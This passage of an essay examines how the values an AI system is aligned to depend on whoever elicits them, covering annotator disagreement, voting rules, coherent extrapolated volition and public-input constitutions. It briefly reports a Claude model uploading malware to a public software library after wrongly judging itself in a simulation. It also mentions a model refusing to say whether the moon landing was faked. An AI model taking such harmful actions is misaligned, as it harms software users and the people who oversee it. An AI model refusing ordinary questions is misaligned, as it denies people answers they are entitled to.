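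With so few items, the share of matching labels is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0% to 25% for ValueNet and 1% to 32% for FULCRA, so the check can't show that either dataset is better. With only 40 people per item, the test would also detect a true correlation of 0.3 between an item and its labelled value only about half the time. But if every item had a correlation that strong, we would still expect 9 or 10 matches out of 20. There were only one or two, which is good evidence that most of the labels don't correlate that strongly with what people value.

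Han and colleagues go further and conclude that the labels that didn't match probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes. Their results are weaker evidence for that, partly because they tested each item against ten values and don't mention correcting for multiple tests. If the tests were independent, an item unrelated to any of the values would still have a 40% chance of passing at least one test (1 − 0.95¹⁰). About 8 out of 20 such items would pass, which is close to the 9 and 11 they found. So when an item's label and its correlation indicate different values, the error may be in the correlation rather than the label.

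The labels and the correlations also measure different things. Buying a gift may express kindness even if kind and unkind people buy gifts equally often. An annotator who labels a sentence about the gift as benevolence has described the sentence correctly, but the label is little help in telling how the buyer differs from anyone else. It would be useful to a linguist studying how people write about kindness, but not to a council that wants to know which residents care most about others.

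Han and colleagues then built their own set of 520 items, each a question with a reply, using correlations instead of annotators' labels. Of 5,200 possible correlations with Schwartz's values, they kept the 549 that were significant and larger than 0.3 in either direction. Chance alone would produce over 200. According to these correlations, a reply describing love as emotional connection and shared experience appealed more to people who value power and less to people who value benevolence. This could be a real pattern that no annotator would have guessed, or it could be chance. Repeating the study with new participants would help to tell which.

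### Different assumptions, same data

Checking labels against what people do assumes that their behaviour reveals what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine people's values. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's habits, biases and mistakes. An analyst sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R*. But different pairs of *p* and *R* can produce the same behaviour, just as different pairs of numbers can multiply to 12.

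For example, suppose Anna puts on a jumper when she is alone on a cold evening, but turns up the heating when she has guests. Three analysts explain this as follows:

| How Anna chooses | What she values when alone | What she values with guests |
|---|---|---|
| She does what she values most | Wearing a jumper | Turning up the heating |
| She does what she values least | Turning up the heating | Wearing a jumper |
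| She follows habit, whatever she values | Neither | Neither |

All three explanations fit everything Anna does. Watching her for ten more winters wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the analyst knows what she would do in every situation. The explanation from habit would also fit if the last row had her loving jumpers, hating them or valuing only gold. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values.

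Preferring the simplest explanation would not rule out the second one, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because a programmer only has to reverse the signs of Anna's values and her planner. The explanation from habit is also simple, since it just lists what she does. A realistic explanation would probably need a longer program, because it would have to include how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed and degenerate explanations are simple in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic ones are more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

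Few analysts would believe that Anna always does what she values least, but they could still disagree about why she wears a jumper. One might think she wants to protect the climate. Another might think she would rather use the heating but overestimates what it costs. The council could tell her the real price and see what she does. If she still wore a jumper, the second analyst could give up his theory, or say that she didn't believe the figure or was too used to the jumper to change. More data can rule out some combinations of values and reasoning, but analysts who make different assumptions may still explain Anna's behaviour equally well and recommend different policies.

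Identical predictions are less of a problem in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one. But someone who wants to help Anna also has to decide whether to subsidise her heating.

An account of someone's values therefore also contains information about whoever produced it, including their culture and personal history. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assumptions differ, including research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

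One reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. An assumption that nearly everyone makes, such as that people generally don't want to be in pain, won't make analysts disagree. So when analysts agree about someone's values, their agreement may come from shared assumptions rather than from the data.

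Another reply is to use cases in which people's aims are known to learn how they reason. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) develops this idea for computer models. With Anna, researchers could pay her to run a simulated house as cheaply as possible and see whether she overestimates heating costs. If she does, they could allow for that mistake when interpreting what she does at home. This replaces a guess about her reasoning with a measurement, but assumes that she reasons the same way in both houses. When the researchers don't know any of her aims, they need another assumption, such as that she is close to rational. Otherwise, according to the paper, they cannot tell someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its opposite.

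*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values are less complicated than this debate suggests, because people value many things as a means to others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and probably that she values her health and avoiding pain. This is a good reason to think analysts can infer a lot from a few values. But each step relies on an assumption about how Miriam reasons, namely that she chooses sensible means to her ends.

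The simplest reply is to ask people what they value. Most people would accept that Anna is usually sincere when she says she is saving energy to help the climate, and that assumption rules out the absurd explanations. It helps less with ordinary explanations, because people can be wrong about their own motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values. Value elicitation isn't hopeless, but the argument does mean that analysts should state their assumptions about how people reason and show how the results change under other reasonable assumptions.

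### Is disagreement an error?

One view, which might be called the measurement view, is that disagreement between annotators is measurement error caused by an unclear task, poor guidelines or careless work. The best argument for this view is that a label on a citizen's comment is a claim about the citizen, who presumably had something in mind when she wrote it. If one annotator says she cares about her family and another says she cares only about her freedom, at least one of them has misread her, and a council has no reason to care about the annotators' own outlooks. Many disagreements do have mundane causes. Those in CIVICS mostly came from unclear rules, and annotators who label the same items twice often give different labels the second time.

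Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between annotators can be information worth keeping. Parappan and Henao (2026) argue in *Labels have Human Values* that people with different values can legitimately disagree about subjective questions, such as whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. They object to majority voting because it discards minority views, and to training a model on everyone's labels without distinguishing between annotators because the most common outlook then dominates.

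The case for perspectivism is strongest when the question is about the reader. If a joke offends one group and amuses another, there may be no single right answer to whether it is offensive. But a citizen who writes a comment could have told us what she meant. A perspectivist can reply that when we can't ask her, the minority may be right. Suppose 3 of 20 annotators see religious duty in a comment asking for churches to reopen, and the other 17 see a wish for company. If those three are the only churchgoers, a majority vote would discard the reading of the people most likely to understand the comment.

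This is a good reason to keep the minority's reading, but disagreement between annotators doesn't show how the public is divided. If half of the annotators see security in a comment and half see freedom, the comment may be ambiguous, or the annotators may be projecting their own values onto it, as some of the people who read social media posts for Epstein and colleagues may have done.

Telling errors from real differences in reading first requires more than two annotators. If 17 out of 18 agree, the other one may have made a mistake, but a nine–nine split is unlikely to be due to one careless person. Artstein describes a study in which 18 annotators marked what expressions in a text referred to. They could mark an expression as ambiguous, but their systematic disagreements revealed many more ambiguous cases than they reported.

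Researchers can also check whether the same people keep disagreeing with the others. In another study that Artstein describes, five annotators judged computer-generated sentences. Alpha was 0.71 for all five and 0.74 without the annotator called E, but it ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 between pairs. The three pairs that agreed least all included E. Artstein points out that this doesn't make E's judgments worse. It is still a reason to ask how E understood the task. If E gave the same labels again a few weeks later and could explain them, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

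Differences that follow people's backgrounds, as with the medical records, are better evidence of different readings, though two groups may also have understood the instructions differently. Giving rewritten instructions to new annotators would test this. If the difference disappeared, the task had probably been unclear, unless the new instructions told everyone which reading to choose.

For a consultation, the most direct test would be to show participants two or three readings of their own comment and ask which, if any, is closest to what they meant. If they usually chose the majority's reading, that would favour the measurement view. If they often chose a reading that only annotators with backgrounds similar to their own had given, discarding minority readings would be a mistake.

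### What each remedy does

Training reduces dependence on the annotator if new people can learn to apply the same rules. Artstein wants annotators to follow written guidelines because anyone can read them. If trainees pick up their trainer's unwritten habits, the results depend on the trainer instead of the annotator, and researchers who test only one team won't notice.

Narrower labels leave less to interpret, so annotators will agree more often about whether a comment "objects to unequal energy prices" than about whether it expresses fairness. That makes the labelling less dependent on who does it. However, if the council wants to know about fairness, someone still has to decide which narrow labels count towards it. If researchers leave that decision to each analyst, the findings about fairness will still depend on who does the analysis.

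Merging labels is less promising. Artstein advises rewriting the instructions and testing them again rather than merging labels afterwards, because the options annotators have affect what they choose. In one of his studies, three annotators sorted what users said to a computer character. Alpha was 0.49 for detailed categories and 0.50 for broad types, so merging hardly helped. Alpha was only 0.38 for whether an utterance fitted any of the categories. If annotators of values disagree mainly about whether a comment expresses any value, merging the values won't fix that disagreement either.

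Discussion can correct mistakes, such as overlooking a word or misunderstanding a rule. But it can also hide the results' dependence on the annotators, as can happen when Axies groups merge their lists. Discussion reduces that dependence only if the group writes down its decisions as rules that outsiders can apply with the same results.

Majority voting and averaging both reduce the effect of individual annotators, but they treat minority readings differently. Suppose two ministries label the same 100 complaints about energy prices, and each gives every complaint to 15 people drawn at random from its own pool of annotators. The chance that an annotator will see fairness in a given complaint is 30% in the first ministry's pool and 60% in the second's.

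| | Complaints counted as fairness, by averaging | Complaints counted as fairness, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| **First ministry (30%)** | 30 | 5 |
| **Second ministry (60%)** | 60 | 79 |

If 5 of the 15 annotators see fairness in a complaint, averaging counts it as one third fairness, so on average the 30-point difference between the pools remains. Majority voting increases the difference to 74 points because it turns a modest tendency into a nearly unanimous result. Voting will look very reliable within each ministry. If the first ministry repeated the exercise with new annotators from its pool, it would again find fairness in about 5 complaints. So voting makes the results depend less on individual annotators, but it can make them depend more on the pool and make that dependence harder to notice. Publishing the full split of labels makes it easier to see.

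There are two ways to model annotators. The first assumes that each item has one correct label. Artstein describes a model by Passonneau and Carpenter that estimates the correct labels and how likely each annotator is to confuse one label with another. If an annotator often marks security where the correct label seems to be conformity, the model allows for it. This can remove much individual error. But because the model infers the correct labels from the annotators' own answers, it may treat the three churchgoers as inaccurate and reproduce a mistake that most annotators share, which would hide the dependence much as a vote does.

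The second approach predicts how different people would label a text, without deciding who is right. Models of individual annotators work less well for people who weren't in the training data, and knowing an annotator's earlier answers improved Epstein and colleagues' predictions only slightly. Parappan and Henao instead model groups, and train their system to be calibrated for each one. If it gives a 70% chance that members of a group will call certain texts toxic, about 70% of that group's labels for those texts should be "toxic". They report that their system predicts labels more accurately than earlier methods and better preserves minority views.

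Modelling groups reveals dependence on the annotators but doesn't remove it. It also makes the results depend partly on the analyst, who has to choose the groups. Parappan and Henao describe three ways to do this. Analysts can cluster the reasons that annotators give for their labels, sort the labels using an existing list such as Schwartz's, or group annotators by characteristics such as age, ethnicity or location. An analyst who clusters reasons also has to choose the number of clusters, and can do so by reading summaries of them and judging which make sense. Two analysts could easily end up with different groups. Even if they chose the same ones, a council using the model would learn only that churchgoers tend to see religious duty in a comment where others see a wish for company. Someone would still have to decide which reading to use, or how much weight to give each.

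## What happens to an AI system when its target values depend on the operator?

An AI system that acts on elicited values can behave differently depending on who elicited them. Two operators may study the same citizens and produce systems that decide many cases differently, even though neither operator decides any case directly.

### From the operator's choices to the system's behaviour

A system that scores options against a list of values can't weigh a value that isn't on the list. In the test of Axies, one group's energy list included energy independence, and the other group's had no obvious match for it. Suppose a planning system compares two energy plans. The first scores 8.1 on the other values and 0 on energy independence, while the second scores 8.0 and 10. Without energy independence on its list, the system picks the first plan, gaining 0.1 on the other values but losing the second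 plan's energy independence. Underrating the value would have done less damage than leaving it out, because even a weight of 0.02 would have made the second plan win by 8.2 to 8.1.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes an extreme case. He pictures human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives and imagines a programmer who gives a very powerful AI rough copies of only ten. The AI would ignore the others, and might protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

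A classifier, which sorts texts into categories, learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on. In the earlier example of two ministries, majority voting labelled about 5 of 100 complaints as being about fairness in the first ministry and about 79 in the second. If each ministry trained a classifier on its own labels and used it to decide which complaints a fairness officer sees, most complaints would reach the officer if sent to the second ministry but not if sent to the first.

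Chatbots learn from people's judgments less directly. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' tastes then influence answers to questions that no rater saw. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares versions of the same model trained on judgments from different groups of raters. For one small open model, all three versions based on panels designed to reflect the US population outranked a version trained on the whole pool of raters. The language model GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they followed 75 principles from an American public consultation. Five ways of combining its rankings put the versions in the same order, but all five relied on GPT-5.2 and those principles, so comparing them couldn't reveal a bias in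 either.

Operators can also put values into writing. In the training method Constitutional AI, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its judgments replace many of the human ratings. The list of principles is called a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the company's constitution a crucial part of training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than crowd workers' unexplained choices.

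The wording of a principle matters as well as its subject. *C3AI* (2025) reports an earlier finding that a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control. An operator who summarizes complaints about rude replies as "be good to people" gives the system less specific guidance than one who writes "don't mock the user".

However, a written principle doesn't fully determine what a system does. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always follow its constitution. The article describes a Claude model that uploaded malware to a public software library after wrongly concluding that it was on a simulated internet. Two different constitutions might therefore lead to much the same behaviour, so a test of operator independence at this stage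 has to compare the systems' actions as well as their constitutions.

### Splitting a value

Suppose an AI system advises a government during a lockdown. Its operator gives 100 citizens a list of values, each citizen chooses the one they care about most, and the system serves the value chosen most often. One operator's list includes "well-being", which 45 citizens choose, while 40 choose safety and 15 the economy. The system therefore recommends letting people visit nursing homes again. Another operator's list has "mental health" and "pleasure" instead of "well-being". The citizens' views are the same, but the 45 who chose well-being now split, with 25 choosing mental health and 20 choosing pleasure. Safety wins with 40, so the system recommends keeping the homes closed to visitors.

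This kind of split occurred in the Axies test, where one of the two Covid lists contained well-being and the other contained mental health and pleasure.

The trouble comes from counting only first choices. Someone who chose pleasure might still prefer mental health to safety, but the count ignores this. If citizens rank all the values, an operator can use a rule that takes it into account:

- In a Borda count, a value gets no points for each last place, one for each second-to-last place, and so on.
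- In a runoff, the operator repeatedly drops the value with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each citizen's next choice.
- In pairwise comparison, the winner is the value that beats every other value head to head.

To compare these rules, we assume that citizens who put well-being first put safety second, that those who put safety first put well-being second, and that both groups put the economy last. On the long list, everyone ranks the two halves of well-being next to each other, and all but the 20 who care most about pleasure rank mental health above pleasure. The table gives each rule's winner on the short list, then on the long one.

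| Rule | The 15 economy citizens put well-being second | They put safety second |
|---|---|---|
| **Most first choices** | Well-being, then safety | Well-being, then safety |
| **Borda count** | Well-being, then mental health | Safety, then mental health |
| **Runoff** | Well-being, then mental health | Safety, then safety |
| **Pairwise comparison** | Well-being, then mental health | Safety, then safety |

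Runoffs and pairwise comparison avoid the problem. Either safety wins on both lists, or well-being wins on the short list and one of its halves wins on the long one. The Borda count has the opposite fault, because splitting a value can help it win. When the economy citizens prefer safety, safety beats well-being by 140 points to 130 on the short list, but mental health beats safety by 210 to 195 on the long one. An operator who favored well-being could split it on purpose so that one of its halves would win.

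This protection depends on citizens ranking the two halves next to each other. If a woman ranks mental health first and pleasure last, they were never one value to her, and the longer list has revealed that difference. Pairwise comparison also needs a rule for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Another solution is to weigh all the values instead of serving only the top one. If reopening the homes helps well-being and the economy, while keeping them closed helps safety, reopening wins by 60 to 40 on both the short list (45 + 15) and the long one (25 + 20 + 15). This works if reopening helps both halves of well-being equally. If visits did nothing for pleasure, the options would tie at 40 each on the long list, but that change would reflect a fact about visits that the short list left out.

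An analyst could also merge mental health and pleasure back together before counting, but another might merge mental health with safety under "health", which would then win with 65. Merging therefore avoids the problem only if operators agree on which values belong together. None of these rules can restore a value that the operator never listed.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Unstable rankings are a measurement problem, but Yudkowsky gives a moral reason for wanting the aims of a powerful AI not to depend on who builds it. He proposes that a superintelligent AI begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Since Fred wants the diamond, in a sense he wants box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's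 wishes in this way, on moral as well as factual questions, and act where those wishes agree strongly enough. He means this only as a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

He argues that the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a bigger say than anyone else. He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting procedure. If a superintelligence will serve its builders' values, everyone with different values has a reason to stop them or to build one first.

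Yudkowsky considers what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answers that the AI would probably destroy everything because of a technical mistake, and that well-intentioned researchers are likely to make such a mistake before they do. He then supposes that the programmers are brilliant and careful enough to solve the technical problems. In this scenario they still have al-Qaeda's morals, but they know they aren't wise and fear ruining the future of Islam through an error they can't see.

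To guard against this, they imagine an equally careful atheistic American Jew building a superintelligence, and ask what advice would keep him from ruining that future. One suggests telling him to follow the Qur'an. The others object that he would never take this advice, and might misinterpret the Qur'an if he did. They need advice general enough to save someone from fundamental errors he doesn't know he is making. To persuade him to accept it, they could point out that he would want them to follow the same advice, so they should follow it too.

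Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give terrorists who honestly wanted to avoid a disaster, and follows it himself. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and thought faster. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since they couldn't get him to include only Islam. And they might want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam, as they expect people would.

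The passage is about what advice people with opposed values could give each other. It doesn't imply that their values are equally good or that they would build the same system. Yudkowsky sets aside builders who simply want to rule the world and builders who never suspect that they are wrong. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining builders would have anything to fight over.

Choosing this procedure also imposes something on everyone, as Yudkowsky concedes: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Programmers must define what it means to know more, how far to extrapolate and whose minds to include, and he accepts that different reasonable definitions might lead to different outcomes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, replies that some choices still impose less on other people than others. That is a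 good answer to the claim that all choices are equally selfish, but it defends the builders' motives and doesn't show that two well-meaning teams would get the same result.

Someone might also reject the symmetry. She could want al-Qaeda's programmers to consult all of humanity but still trust her own judgement over humanity's, because she has good reasons to think al-Qaeda is wrong. This position is consistent if she cares only about the outcome, but it wouldn't prevent a fight, because al-Qaeda's programmers would say the same about her.

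Minorities have reason to worry, since the starting procedure guarantees no rights. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that, even after extrapolation, 80% of people would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refuses to write in a bill of rights, which he sees as a way of taking over the world, and he expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and either approve or stop it. That would limit what the judge could impose, but the judge could also make mistakes, and a minority might reasonably prefer a list of rights even if some were wrong.

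Checking the outcome also gives the programmers some power back. If they can reject two results and accept a third, they have chosen among three futures, which Yudkowsky counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence. He would allow this but strongly warns against going through sixteen solutions (4 bits) to find a good one. Analysts of a public consultation face the same temptation. In the lockdown example, an analyst who counts first choices needs to try only two lists to get the winner she prefers.

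Even a rule that looks fair can give a small group enormous power. Arbital discusses a bargaining model in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. A 2023 note there credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and this suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If bargaining fails, everyone else faces a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of at most +1, which averages −0.01 at best and is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand control of all resources in return for not causing that suffering. A well-meaning builder could easily choose this model without noticing the flaw.

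Nobody can carry out the full procedure today, and Arbital calls it far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. Its moral test is easier to use, since an operator can ask whether she would accept her own procedure if people whose values she opposes were running it. A wind-energy company and a group fighting its turbines might both accept a rule for merging values if it was fixed before the comments arrived, but neither would let the other merge values as it saw fit.

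### Public input and the staff who process it

In 2023, researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried drawing up a constitution for an AI from public input. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.

Before anyone voted, the researchers screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI and wrote 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They then moderated the participants' statements down to 275, mainly by removing duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or unclear. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything.

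Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, with similar voting patterns. Each statement got the score

P(agree | A) × P(agree | B),

where each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group would agree. A statement therefore needed support in both groups. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, which a statement with 85% support in each group would just have missed, at 0.7225.

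*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring protected the smaller group, about a third of the participants, because strong opposition within it could keep a statement out. A minority too small to form its own group had no such protection.

Two people separately counted the ideas in the statements, and three people separately merged similar statements, settling their differences by consensus both times. They merged statements so that an idea wouldn't gain extra influence in training just because several people had submitted it. Splitting well-being made it lose in the lockdown example, but splitting an idea here could have made it stronger. The researchers then reworded the statements as instructions to the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that all these choices could affect how well the principles represent the public.

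The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public model showed less social bias than the Anthropic model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well on maths and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the Anthropic model refused to answer.

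This is good evidence that a different constitution can change a model's behaviour. But it doesn't show how much of the public model's behaviour came from the public and how much from the staff. A second team could test this by writing its own constitution from the same statements and training a third model. If the third model differed from the public model as much as Anthropic's model did, it would be hard to say that the public had determined the behaviour. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, but no second team appears to have tried this.

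For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review 5 to 20 prompts each and rank four possible answers to each prompt. Staff chose prompts whose ideal answer might be subjective. A language model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the language model about 80% of the time. That figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently.

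OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a language model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect suicidal intent. The automated process missed this. Two variants of the automated process produced many of the same proposals. This overlap is encouraging, but one team designed both variants and might have built the same assumptions into them.

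Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside, after considering safety policy, practical constraints and changes already under way. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Several operators worked on the study at different stages, but no second team repeated the whole process.

Staff had a more obvious role in *Claude's Constitution*, the 84-page document that Anthropic published in January 2026. It credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. According to the Harvard Gazette article, the outside reviewers included a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, points out that Anthropic doesn't present the document as coming from the governed. The company has also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what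 they want from AI, but the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses their answers to illustrate AI's benefits.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected US citizens choose three constitutions, and that following one of them be a condition for federal contracts. The citizens would choose among drafts submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public with enough signatures. However, whoever prepared the citizens' three-month briefing could influence which drafts they preferred.

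As a first check that takes little work, developers running public-input projects could repeat only the drafting, giving several drafters, human or AI, the same public statements and comparing the principles they write. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) used a similar check on constitutions that a language model drafted from the records of 40 sessions in which AI agents had deliberated. It repeated the drafting with another company's model in case the results reflected one drafter's habits.

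### How much independence is enough?

A method whose results vary between operators may be reliable enough for one decision but not for a closer one. Suppose that support for reopening nursing homes is 10 points ahead of support for keeping them closed, and that different operators' estimates of this lead are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 5. About 2% of operators would put the wrong option ahead, and two operators would recommend different options about 4% of the time. If the lead were only 5 points, with the same standard deviation, 16% would put the wrong option ahead and two operators would disagree 27% of the time.

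How much disagreement is acceptable also depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could correct it. A 27% chance of disagreement is tolerable when a council decides how formal its chatbot should sound, because it can change the setting next week. The same chance is much harder to accept when the decision is whether isolated people can see their families. The standard should be highest for a system that nobody could correct later, the case Yudkowsky is concerned with.

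A government could require three separate teams to recommend a drastic step before taking it. If each team had a 16% chance of recommending it wrongly and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would do so only 0.4% of the time. Teams with similar training might make the same mistake, which would weaken this protection. A serious objection from one team could still be enough to delay the step. Yudkowsky similarly suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he later treats this as an optional part of his proposal.

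Operators' agreement on a decision may not be enough to protect everyone it affects. Suppose ten operators all recommend closing places of worship, but only two list religious duty, the value that matters most to 3% of citizens. Leaving it out doesn't change the recommendation, but it could affect whether the system looks for a way to let those citizens worship safely. To protect them, an operator needs to check that the lists match as well as the decisions.

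### Open judgement

Sometimes operators can't reach the independence a decision calls for, and someone still has to choose the system's aims. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, argue that waiting has its own risks. They warn that "sovereign" models without a deliberate constitution could default to norms set by the leading AI companies. They propose that people repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution, and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined.

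In the lockdown example, an operator could mark "well-being comes before safety" as contested, because it depends on how she divides up well-being. Developers could then train the system to explain both positions or refer the case to a person. The provision would still depend on the operator, but the system wouldn't treat her choice as the public's verdict. Operators might disagree about what counts as contested, so a second team should check those marks too.

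Openness helps others find where a result depends on the operator. For a public consultation, this would mean publishing the original answers, the reasons for leaving any out, and the results under other reasonable lists and rules. In a statement that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree*, Anthropic says it publishes its constitution for a related reason, so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended and give useful feedback.

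But a company can publish a document without being accountable for it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi complains that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve changes. He suggests that it commit to consulting Amanda Askell, who worked on the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either. That would be an improvement, but Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its product. People affected by the system would have more protection if they could demand reasons for a disputed choice and have an outside team repeat the step where it was made.

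Public input may also make the staff's choices look more democratic than they are. Huang and colleagues say they try not to claim too strongly that their participants' input represents the will of the American public. A company that does claim public support for a principle should publish the statements behind it and the votes they received, so that readers can see how much of the wording came from its staff.
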